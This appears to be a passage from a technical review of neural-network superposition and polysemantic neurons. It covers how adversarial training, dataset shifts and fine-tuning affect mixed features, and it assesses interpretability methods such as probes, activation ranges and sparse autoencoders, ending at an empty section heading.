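Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects vulnerability to adversarial attacks and vice versa, using toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Networks trained on sparser data represented more features per dimension and were more vulnerable. Adversarial training at the same sparsity reduced both effects. In one pair of networks, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features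 in the ordinary network but few in the adversarially trained one.

However, the number of features per dimension did not fully predict vulnerability. Vulnerability dropped when features formed opposite pairs, and the robust networks resisted attacks better than their superposition alone would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of directions are safer than others with the same load.

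Gorton and Lewis then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier. For the same number of active dictionary directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust classifiers more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also raised the concurrent load, measured by the number of active directions. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated 126 directions on average, and images from a strong multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker one-step attack produced almost no increase there.

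This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the toy networks. Robust training could make activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason, and a dictionary may need more directions to describe any unusual activation. Gorton and Lewis also could not vary superposition in ResNet18 to see whether the network's vulnerability changed.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network abandon the features that attacks can easily disrupt. Elimadi trained the same kind of toy network on 30 strong features, with a maximum value of 6, and 70 weak ones, with a maximum of 0.2. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Without it, the network kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels. In a related experiment with equally strong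 features, those that survived adversarial training tended towards opposite pairs.

The size of the attacks makes the exact match less remarkable. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. At the sparsest setting, an attack so constructed has a length of nearly 1, about five times the largest possible value of a weak feature. A network could hardly preserve signals that small. The experiment does show how dropping features can reduce superposition, but strong and weak features may differ much less in real data.

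### When robust training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated every dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activation. From these shares they computed a number of "effective features",

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

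Four directions with equal shares count as 4 effective features. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, they count as about 2.6. Dividing the effective number of features, F, by the number of neurons gives an estimate of storage load. In toy networks with known features, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated from the weights.

Adversarial training up to doubled the number of effective features in image classifiers that distinguished only two classes. With ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by up to 60 per cent in some layers. In single-layer networks, adversarial training reduced the number on every task when there were 8 neurons, but raised it even with ten classes when there were 512. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and deep layers gained up to four times as many, but the gain disappeared when the network was a quarter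 as wide.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features to a network with spare capacity but forces a crowded network to drop some. This fits the overall trends, but not every result. The researchers could not explain why, in some networks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features while stronger training reduced it below the starting level.

The conflict with the toy experiments may be smaller than it looks. A toy network has a fixed list of features to reconstruct, so adversarial training can make it drop some but can't make it learn new ones, whereas a classifier can learn additional evidence for the same class. The two studies of ResNet-18 also used very different tasks. Gorton and Lewis's classifiers sorted ImageNet images into 1,000 classes, while the network of Bereska and colleagues had ten classes and probably more spare capacity.

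A higher count also does not necessarily mean more harmful interference, because F depends on how activity is divided among dictionary directions and does not include the overlaps between them. A layer with unused dimensions could add features without making existing ones overlap more, and a crowded layer could rearrange its features to interfere less harmfully without dropping any. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks analysed in the same way, because the quality and settings of the autoencoder affect it. Their results show that robust training does not always reduce the number of features, but they do not establish whether it reduces aligned interference.

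### Several tasks in one prompt

"Superposition" can also refer more loosely to a language model seeming to perform several tasks at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts containing worked examples of different tasks in random order. One prompt had 20 sums with answers in digits, 20 in English words, 20 in French words and 20 in Spanish words. It ended with "91 + 83" and no indication of which kind of answer to give.

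The researchers measured the probability the model gave each correct answer. For this prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. A model that exactly matched the mix of examples would have given each 0.25. Across four sets of tasks, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave noticeable probability to the answers to at least two tasks. A small model trained only on single-task prompts also divided its probability between two tasks when a prompt mixed them. Larger Qwen-1.5 models generally included answers to more of the tasks among their most likely outputs.

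To look inside the models, Xiong and colleagues used task vectors, activations that represent which task the examples in a prompt call for. Inserting such a vector while the model processes a new question can make it perform the task without any examples. In Llama-3 8B, the vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the separate tasks, at positions that followed the proportions of the examples. The researchers then inserted a weighted average of two task vectors,

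λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂,

and the model again divided its probability between the two answers. However, it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt, and the division followed λ less closely. Averaging task vectors can therefore produce a blend, but it does not fully explain how the model responds to mixed examples.

None of this shows that the tasks share neurons. Two task vectors can be perpendicular, in which case their average contains both without any interference. The output can also be a blend even if each task has its own neurons, since the model only has to weight the two results:

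P(answer) ≈ P(task 1) × P(answer given task 1) + P(task 2) × P(answer given task 2).

Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can behave in this way. Their construction runs the tasks in parallel on separate attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They distinguish the effect from feature superposition because they observed the effect mainly in the model's final output.

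The blend rarely lasts beyond one token. Once the model has produced the first part of one task's answer, such as a French word, it usually continues with that task alone. To test whether two tasks share neurons, a researcher would have to disable the neurons that one task depends on and check whether performance on the other also drops.

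## Changes of data that alter what a unit appears to do

A neuron that seemed to have one function may seem to have several once the data change. There are three possible explanations. The neuron may have had all its functions from the start but shown only one on the first dataset, in which case the new data revealed the mixing and did not cause it. Features that used to appear separately may now appear together and interfere, although the weights are the same. Or the network may have continued training on the new data, and this training may have changed the neuron.

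### A BERT neuron on three datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons with a clear meaning in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT places a special token at the start of each text, and its final layer represents that token by 768 numbers, which programmers often use as a summary of the text. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and collected the sentences that produced its highest values.

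Neuron 221 first looked like a detector of song titles. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences instead began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In about 198,000 sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. The same model processed all three datasets, with no further training.

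To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether they had something in common. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (which combines all 768 neurons with random weights), or random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
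|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random directions looked meaningful about as often as the neurons, and their patterns were about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons. With so few sets, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it provided no evidence that the neurons were special. Across four datasets (the fourth was a larger sample of Wikipedia), each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

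### How a direction can look meaningful

There is no reason to expect a random direction to detect anything in particular, so its patterns need another explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT might represent a concept. A *global* concept becomes steadily more common along some direction, whatever the starting point. A *dataset-level* concept does so only within the region of activation space that one dataset occupies. A *local* concept forms a cluster and does not become steadily more common along any direction.

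Local concepts can mislead a researcher who looks only at top examples. Suppose each sentence is a point on a map, and questions about songs form a cluster near the eastern edge. The ten easternmost points may then all be about songs, although moving east does not generally lead to more songs. A second dataset covers another part of the map, where the easternmost cluster is about battles. A researcher could wrongly label "east" a song detector based on the first dataset, or a battle detector based on the second.

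Two findings about BERT's activation space are consistent with this explanation. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from based on its activations, so the datasets occupy different regions of the space. Top-activating sentences that shared a pattern also resembled close neighbours in the full space more than those without one did. This comparison alone can't distinguish local concepts from global ones, but the patterns changed with the dataset, and a global concept would not have.

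Some directions in BERT do have a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each dataset by a neuron's value, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given token, such as a word or punctuation mark, appeared in each group. By chance, a token's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the five groups for 1.7 per cent of neuron-token pairs. Within a single dataset, it did so for 23 to 30 per cent. For about 1.6 per cent of pairs, it rose in all four datasets or fell in all four, compared with the 0.06 per cent or so that the single-dataset rates would give if the datasets were unrelated. Most of the trends in one dataset therefore do not hold in the others. The tokens with the most trends across all four were quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is", which are poor candidates for the concepts researchers usually hope to find.

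The experiment does not show that the song-title neuron has several functions, though it is often taken as an example of a neuron that does. Nobody changed neuron 221 to see whether BERT's treatment of songs, dates or pockets changed with it. If all three patterns are local, the neuron detects none of them. The experiment does show that a label based on one dataset can fail on another, both for single neurons and for combinations of neurons.

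The same problem appeared later with the "prime factors" neuron in the Pythia models. That neuron was inside a layer, after a nonlinearity, so the effect is not limited to BERT's final output. A larger sample of text was enough to change its top examples, without a deliberate switch to another kind of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Pooling the datasets may not be enough. When they compared the ranges of a neuron's ten highest values in two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. The top ten sentences from the pooled data would often come from a single dataset, so they would not show what the neuron does on the others.

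### Features that begin to appear together

New data can also cause errors that were absent before, even if the researcher has identified every feature correctly. The smallest example is again the shared number h = f₁ − f₂ from Shi and colleagues, which a ReLU readout misreads only when both features are active. If the features never occur together in training, every reading is correct. If they later occur together on a fraction q of inputs, both readings have a squared error of 1 on those inputs, and the average total error is

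2 × q = 2q.

Suppose each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs before and after the change. The table compares a layer that stores f₁ and f₂ in one shared number with a layer that stores only f₁ and always reads f₂ as 0.

| How often the features meet | q | Error when sharing | Error when storing only f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| As often as by chance | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
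| On half of each feature's inputs | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Always | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Sharing therefore remains worthwhile until each feature occurs with the other more than half the time. The change could be hard to notice because only the joint frequency differs. Each feature is as common as before, and the average number of active features is 0.1 in every row. Top examples would not reveal the problem either, since the unit is inactive on exactly the inputs where the readings fail.

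Training often gives opposite directions to features that never occur together, as Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models. This arrangement is vulnerable to changes in the data.

The opposite change can do harm too. When two features usually occur together, a network can use one to help read the other, and the reading suffers if they separate. Prieto and colleagues give a formula for this in a linear network that compresses features into m dimensions and reconstructs them. Leaving out the bias, the reading of feature i is

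P_ii f_i + (contributions from the other features),

where P_ii is the proportion of the reading that comes from the feature itself. If the training data vary in at most m independent ways, the other features contribute exactly (1 − P_ii) f_i, and the total is correct. A feature with a P_ii of 0.1 gets nine tenths of its reading from the features around it. If it appears alone, its reading falls from 1 to 0.1. Prieto and colleagues accordingly note that interference lines up less well with the signal on test examples whose correlations differ from those in training.

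The Wikipedia network failed to read the word "Beatles" in isolation, which is a similar effect in practice. However, a single-word input is an extreme change, so this result does not show how large the error would be under a more realistic one.

This evidence comes from worked examples and small networks that reconstruct their inputs. A direct test in a language model would need two known features that share units. The experimenter would keep each feature's frequency constant, vary how often the two occur together, and check both the readings and the model's answers. The mixed-task prompts of Xiong and colleagues come close to such a test, but it is unknown whether those tasks share any neurons.

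### Further training on narrow data

The arrangement h = f₁ − f₂ works poorly if the two features always occur together, so continued training favors replacing it. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses this idea to explain why language models lose general abilities after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

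The argument starts by splitting the toy models' reconstruction loss by how many features are active at once. In broad training data, the features in any given group are seldom active together, so inputs with only one of them active matter most to the loss, and the network keeps the features' directions nearly perpendicular. In a narrow dataset, such as one of arithmetic problems, the features relevant to the task are active together on most inputs. If capacity is short, the network can reduce interference by merging these features.

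For two perpendicular features a and b, with directions f_a and f_b, the merged direction is

u = (f_a + f_b)/√2.

Nothing is lost as long as a and b always occur together with equal values. On general text, however, a may occur alone. Passing it through the merged direction gives

(u · f_a) u = ½ f_a + ½ f_b.

When features a and b merge and only a occurs in the text, each appears at half strength. Chen and colleagues call the false reading for b a "ghost signal". If ten features merge, each appears at one tenth strength when any one of them occurs. A unit that previously responded only to a would now also respond to b, so in this account further training actually creates a mixed function.

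The ghost signal can then change which token gets the highest score, most easily when the correct token has only a small lead. Suppose the correct token leads a competitor by 1 point. If the false reading of b raises the competitor's score by 1.5 points relative to the correct token's, the competitor moves ahead by half a point.

Chen and colleagues derive the merging step mathematically, and their main experiments test its expected consequences. They fine-tuned Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models on 14 tasks and measured general ability as the average accuracy on 44 other benchmarks. In the ordinary procedure, they trained each model on the task together with a sample of general data. Their own procedure, AEGIS, added a penalty whenever the correct token's lead over its competitors on the general data moved too far from its value in the original model.

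General ability was higher with AEGIS than with ordinary fine-tuning in all 42 combinations of model and task in the main comparison, by 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. The comparison leaves out the original models, so it does not show how much ability fine-tuning removed. The smallest differences could be due to chance, but the consistent direction across all 42 is good evidence that the penalty helps.

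The researchers also searched the general benchmarks for new reversals, cases in which the correct token led a competitor before fine-tuning and trailed it afterwards. The counts for Qwen2.5-7B, in millions, were as follows.

| Fine-tuning task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Half the parameters frozen | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 5.70 | 5.75 | 4.31 |
| Arithmetic problems | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.55 |
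| Writing code | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.37 |

AEGIS prevented between a quarter and a third of the reversals. This is weaker support for the theory than it may appear, because the AEGIS penalty acts directly on these leads and would reduce reversals whatever their cause. A reversal does not always add a mistake, since the correct token may already have trailed another competitor. But if the answer was correct, one reversal is enough to make it wrong.

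The middle column, which is more relevant to shared neurons, shows results from CLUE, an earlier method that locates the parameters a task depends on and freezes half of the model before fine-tuning. If separate parameters served separate abilities, and CLUE had found the right ones, freezing the others should have protected general ability, but the number of reversals hardly changed. Chen and colleagues argue that such methods are limited because the parameters left free also serve unrelated features. The result fits that argument, but it could also mean that CLUE froze the wrong parameters.

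Adding general data to the fine-tuning set can protect a rare feature only if the data contain it. If a feature occurs once in a million examples, the probability that N examples all lack it is about e^(−N/1,000,000). Reducing this probability to 5 per cent for a single feature takes about three million examples.

An experimenter could test for merging directly by measuring the overlap between known feature directions before and after fine-tuning, then checking whether features whose directions moved closer together cause false readings on general text. Full merging is doubtful because the derivation describes the best arrangement for reconstructing features that almost always occur together, while fine-tuning starts from directions the model has already learned and trains it to predict tokens. The loss of general ability could also come from changes other than merging, such as a shift in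 which answers the model tends to give.

### Harder inputs give more concentrated activations

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which a language model predicts its next token. They found that a small number of coordinates accounted for more of this list on harder inputs. If unfamiliar inputs made a network combine more features, one might instead expect their activations to involve more neurons.

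Jin and colleagues mainly measure the share of the sum of the squared values that comes from the largest few per cent of coordinates. For the list (3, 1, 1, 1), the squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the largest quarter of the coordinates contributes 9/12, or 75 per cent. For (1, 1, 1, 1), it contributes 25 per cent. They call this concentration "sparsity", which differs from the sparsity of features in the toy models.

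They varied difficulty in four ways:

- They used harder mathematics problems.
- They added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, raising the number of options from 10 to 15 and then 20.
- They gave the model a passage that contradicted what it had learned, such as a definition of an equation with a false detail.
- They lengthened the background text from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

The last hidden state became more concentrated in each case. With contradictory passages, for instance, the share held by the top 5 per cent of coordinates in Qwen2.5-3B rose by about 0.06. Concentration increased with extra answer options in nearly all of 14 academic subjects.

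The strength of the relationship depends heavily on how one measures it. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems at five levels of difficulty, the correlation between difficulty and concentration in Qwen2.5-7B was above 0.89. On 10,000 problems from a larger collection, DeepMath-103K, it was only 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounted for about 2 and 7 per cent of the variation. Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy for single inputs and clear for whole datasets, so the high figure on MATH-500 probably reflects averages for the five levels. They also report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for Qwen2.5-7B on DeepMath, but with 10,000 problems a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce a p-value that small.

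The effect is mostly limited to the last layers, where longer background texts made a clear difference. They made little difference in the middle layers. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation with the difficulty of the DeepMath problems changed sign, to between −0.07 and −0.09 for the two shares the researchers measured. Any explanation based on shared neurons throughout the model would have to account for this difference between layers.

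Difficulty differs from distribution shift, since a hard mathematics problem may closely resemble the training data. Jin and colleagues controlled familiarity more directly by training small transformers on artificial facts such as "entity 1 has relation 5 to entity 2", some of which followed from others by logical rules. In the largest model, the top 5 per cent of coordinates held 30.3 per cent of the total for facts it had seen, 30.5 per cent for facts it had to infer, and 30.8 per cent for the least familiar inferences. The share rose as familiarity fell, as expected, but the differences are very small, and smaller models showed no consistent order.

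During training, the same share rose from about 27.5 to nearly 32 per cent and then fell back to about 28 per cent, while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues conclude that a model first concentrates on a few useful coordinates and later spreads familiar inputs over many. Unfamiliar inputs would remain concentrated because the model never completed this second stage for them.

### Does concentration mean less mixing?

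Jin and colleagues interpret the result as the model using a narrower set of features on hard inputs. However, their measures count large coordinates, and the number of large coordinates does not reveal how many features are active. Suppose two features have the directions

(1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

Consider two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71). If only the first is active, with value 1, the activation is (0.71, 0.71), and each coordinate holds half of the total. If both are active with value 1, the activation is (1.41, 0), and the first coordinate holds all of it. Activating the second feature therefore makes the activation more concentrated, and the one large coordinate is a mixture of both features. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees would reverse the result without changing the features.

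Concentration can also increase because the smaller coordinates shrink. If one coordinate contributes 100 to the sum of squares on every input, and the combined contribution of the others falls from 100 to 50, its share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The large coordinate has not changed, and the new share does not support any conclusion about its functions.

Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on its responses to many inputs. A neuron could respond to a hundred unrelated features, one at a time, even if only a few coordinates are large on any given input. An activation spread over many coordinates could also consist of many features, each with its own neuron. A more concentrated activation on a hard problem is therefore compatible with more mixing, less mixing or no change.

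Counting active features instead of coordinates can lead to a different conclusion about unusual inputs. In the image classifier that Gorton and Lewis studied, strong adversarial attacks nearly tripled the number of active dictionary directions in the last group of layers. This does not contradict the result for hard mathematics problems, because the networks differ and the inputs are very different. Applying both measures to the same language model and inputs would show whether the activations of hard problems contain fewer features or only fewer large coordinates.

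## Methods for detecting and separating mixed functions

A neuron may respond to both French text and computer code even if the network uses neither response. Shi and colleagues use a six-level scale to grade evidence about a feature by the strength of the claim the evidence supports.

| Level | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Encoded | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activation than without it |
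| Readable | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature to within a chosen tolerance |
| Identified | A method finds the feature's own direction from a sample of activations |
| Substitutable | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistically explained | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to |

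A higher level of evidence does not always include the lower ones, since a later layer can use a feature without recovering its value accurately. To show that a unit has mixed functions, a researcher needs evidence at the chosen level for at least two features.

### Examples from the whole range of activations

The easiest method is to read the texts that activate a unit most strongly. These texts can suggest a convincing label that fails on other data, as happened with the BERT neuron. The method also leaves out texts that activate the unit weakly or moderately.

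*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study of learned dictionaries, counted which tokens produced each level of activation. One dictionary direction was active only on apostrophes, at every level. The residual stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes carried different information at different levels, so a label based on any one part of its range would have been incomplete.

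Even a sample from a unit's whole range of activations shows only what activates the unit. For example, the apostrophe direction was inactive on some apostrophes, and a researcher can find those cases only by starting from texts that contain apostrophes.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, propose a score for how exclusively a neuron responds to one concept. They first rank all neurons by how much information each carries about the concept. If a share r of the neurons carry at least as much as the one in question, its surprisal is −ln r. Its selectivity for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts tested. A neuron in the top 1 per cent for one concept and the top 10 per cent for two others has a selectivity of

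4.6 / (4.6 + 2.3 + 2.3) = 0.5.

Knauer and Rodner tested neurons in TabPFN, a model for tabular data, on diagnosis codes from emergency departments. The highest selectivity score was 0.73, so no neuron responded almost exclusively to one diagnosis. The score depends on the list of concepts, and a shorter list tends to raise it.

### Sorting a neuron's inputs

The examples that activate a mixed neuron often fall into groups, which clustering methods are designed to find automatically. Most group the texts or the activation values. *DUNE* (2026) groups the examples by how much each incoming connection contributed to the neuron's sum.

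Neuron A from the two-neuron layer shows the idea. It computes ReLU(f + c), so its incoming weights are (1, 1). French prose contributes (1, 0) to the sum and an English program contributes (0, 1). Clustering these contributions gives two groups, and the weights split into two subunits:

(1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1).

The subunits together still give the original sum, so the split does not change what the network computes. *DUNE* splits individual units in an image model into three, five or six parts, and also applies the method to neurons in small Gemma and Qwen language models.

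Such a split can show that a neuron has several sources of input, but these can all serve one function. InceptionV1's dog-head neurons, for example, receive separate signals for heads facing left and right, and clustering by contribution would probably separate those signals too. The number of subunits also depends on how finely the researcher clusters.

### Activation ranges

A neuron's functions might also differ in how strongly they activate it. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded neurons in several language models on labelled texts, such as news stories about sport, business or technology. For one neuron and one topic, the values were roughly normally distributed, and different topics often had different means. Their method, NeuronLens, assigns each concept the band

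μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values on texts about that concept. To erase a concept, NeuronLens sets the neuron to zero only when its value falls in the concept's band.

Haider and colleagues compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on every text. They tested both methods on 50 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2's second-to-last layer and 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B's. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points for two sets of labels: four news topics and 14 encyclopedia categories.

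| Model and labels | Target concept, whole neurons | Target concept, band only | Other concepts, whole neurons | Other concepts, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Editing only the band reduced the side effects by up to 25 percentage points and erased the target concept almost as well. The largest reduction was in Llama, which still lost 66 points on concepts the edit was meant to leave alone. GPT-2's results on the encyclopedia categories are more convincing because the remaining side effects were small.

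The bands can overlap substantially. If two concepts have the same σ, the band for one contains 69 per cent of the values for the other when their means are 2σ apart, and 31 per cent when they are 3σ apart. In GPT-2, Haider and colleagues found heavy overlap in the early layers and distinct bands only from about layer 5 or 6.

Editing a band also changes fewer activations than editing the whole neuron, which would reduce the damage regardless of what the band contained. Zeroing an equal number of values in an unrelated band would control for this. Separate bands also don't always mean separate functions. In one Llama neuron's technology band, the stories near the middle were mostly about technology, those near the top mixed technology with business, and some near the bottom had themes from sport or world news. A neuron that tracked one graded property of the text could produce the same pattern.

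### Probes

A sparse probe restricted to a single neuron tests whether that neuron is enough to detect a feature accurately. Repeating this test for many features can reveal neurons that several probes use.

A successful probe shows that a feature is readable, but the probe may be detecting something correlated with it. In a study of chess-playing models that Shi and colleagues review, probes scored 0.89 for whether a player could still castle, even on a randomly initialised model. Castling rights correlate with the number of moves played, which is easy to read from the transcript. Training the same probe on an untrained network is therefore a useful control, especially since many ANDs are also readable in random networks.

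A failed linear probe is also ambiguous, because a layer can hold features that a ReLU readout recovers well but a linear probe does not, as in the example h = f₁ − f₂.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only features that somebody has thought to name. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. Its units are usually called latents, because whether they correspond to the network's features is the question. In the form that Templeton and colleagues used, latent i reads the activation x along a direction uᵢ and writes along a direction vᵢ:

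fᵢ(x) = ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + …

Training minimises the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)|vᵢ|.

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction x̂. The second penalises activity, which favours using few latents at a time, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the factor |vᵢ|, training could shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every vᵢ to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

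The layer with neurons A and B shows how this objective can separate a mixed neuron. Its activation is (f + c, c). Suppose the dictionary has one latent for French, with direction (1, 0), and one for code, with direction (1, 1)/√2. They compute

French latent = ReLU(A − B) and code latent = ReLU(√2 B).

A program with French comments produces the activation (2, 1), and the latents are 1 and 1.41. Their contributions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so neuron A's value of 2 splits into 1 from French and 1 from code.

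A dictionary that used the neurons' own axes would also reconstruct every input perfectly. The penalty favours the feature directions:

| Input | Activation | Penalty with neuron axes | Penalty with feature directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Program, English comments | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Program, French comments | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.41 |

The 2023 study showed that sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of small models yield many latents that people can describe, and the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet showed the same for a commercial model. Neither established that these latents are the features the network uses, and more recent work has focused on that question.

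### Splitting and absorption

The same small layer also shows how the objective can go wrong. A third latent with direction (2, 1)/√5, active only on programs with French comments, can reconstruct those inputs perfectly by itself, which lowers their penalty from 2.41 to 2.24. Suitable weights and biases can keep the other two latents inactive on these inputs. The dictionary with the lowest penalty now has a "French program" latent, although the layer has only two features, and its French latent does not activate on any of the French in programs.

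In this example, the third latent matches a real combination, but Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, constructed a case where the extra latents match nothing. Their data contained only two features, yet a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

*Absorption* is a related failure that occurs when one feature always accompanies another. For instance, the feature for words beginning with S is present whenever the feature for the word "short" is. If each feature has value 1 and their directions are perpendicular, separate latents for the word and the letter together add 2 to the sparsity penalty on "short". A single latent that writes both features adds 1.41, so training favours leaving the letter latent inactive on that word.

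Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S generally worked well but did not activate on "short". A latent for that specific word activated instead. Removing the latent for "short" lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong one, by more than 6 points. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 0.35, although this figure depends on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

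A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, so general latents in the early parts can't depend on specialised ones in the later parts. This reduced absorption of first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

A researcher who counts a neuron's functions by counting its contributing latents may count too many because of splitting, or miss part of a function because of absorption.

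### Known features and random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether dictionaries recover known features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with 20 active on average, and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, one design, BatchTopK, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features.

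This is a demanding test, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with about one active direction for every hundred dimensions in the Gemma-2-9B dictionaries mentioned earlier. Even so, the fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when they were equally common and 43 per cent in the harder version. The experiment shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right directions.

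In real models nobody knows the features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with deliberately restricted ones. In the most successful version, each latent's writing direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These were typical scores:

| Test | Fully trained | Near-random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
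| How well short descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling these directions "near-random" understates how closely training can align them with real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

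Stricter versions are more informative. With completely fixed random writing directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But the score for reading a concept from one latent could still match the score from full training, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

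A different control is to train the autoencoder as usual, but on a randomised language model. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings autoencoders trained on random transformers scored about as well on descriptions and reconstruction as those trained on trained transformers. A good description score may therefore reflect patterns in the text that even a random network preserves.

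### Repeating the training

If a dictionary finds the network's own features, repeated training should find them again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. The usual scores can therefore level off long before the features stop changing.

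Estimates of how many latents reappear across training runs depend on the matching rule. In a GPT-2 study described by Shi and colleagues, 94 per cent of the latents in one small dictionary resembled some latent in another trained from a different random initialization. That rule was less strict because it compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a match. Two runs can also agree only because they started from the same initial directions.

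Unstable latents may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, but lie in subspaces that reappear across runs. Different runs seem to recover the same small subspace with different axes, much as if the axes had been rotated. If so, researchers should make claims about the subspace rather than about one latent's label.

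### The defenders' reply

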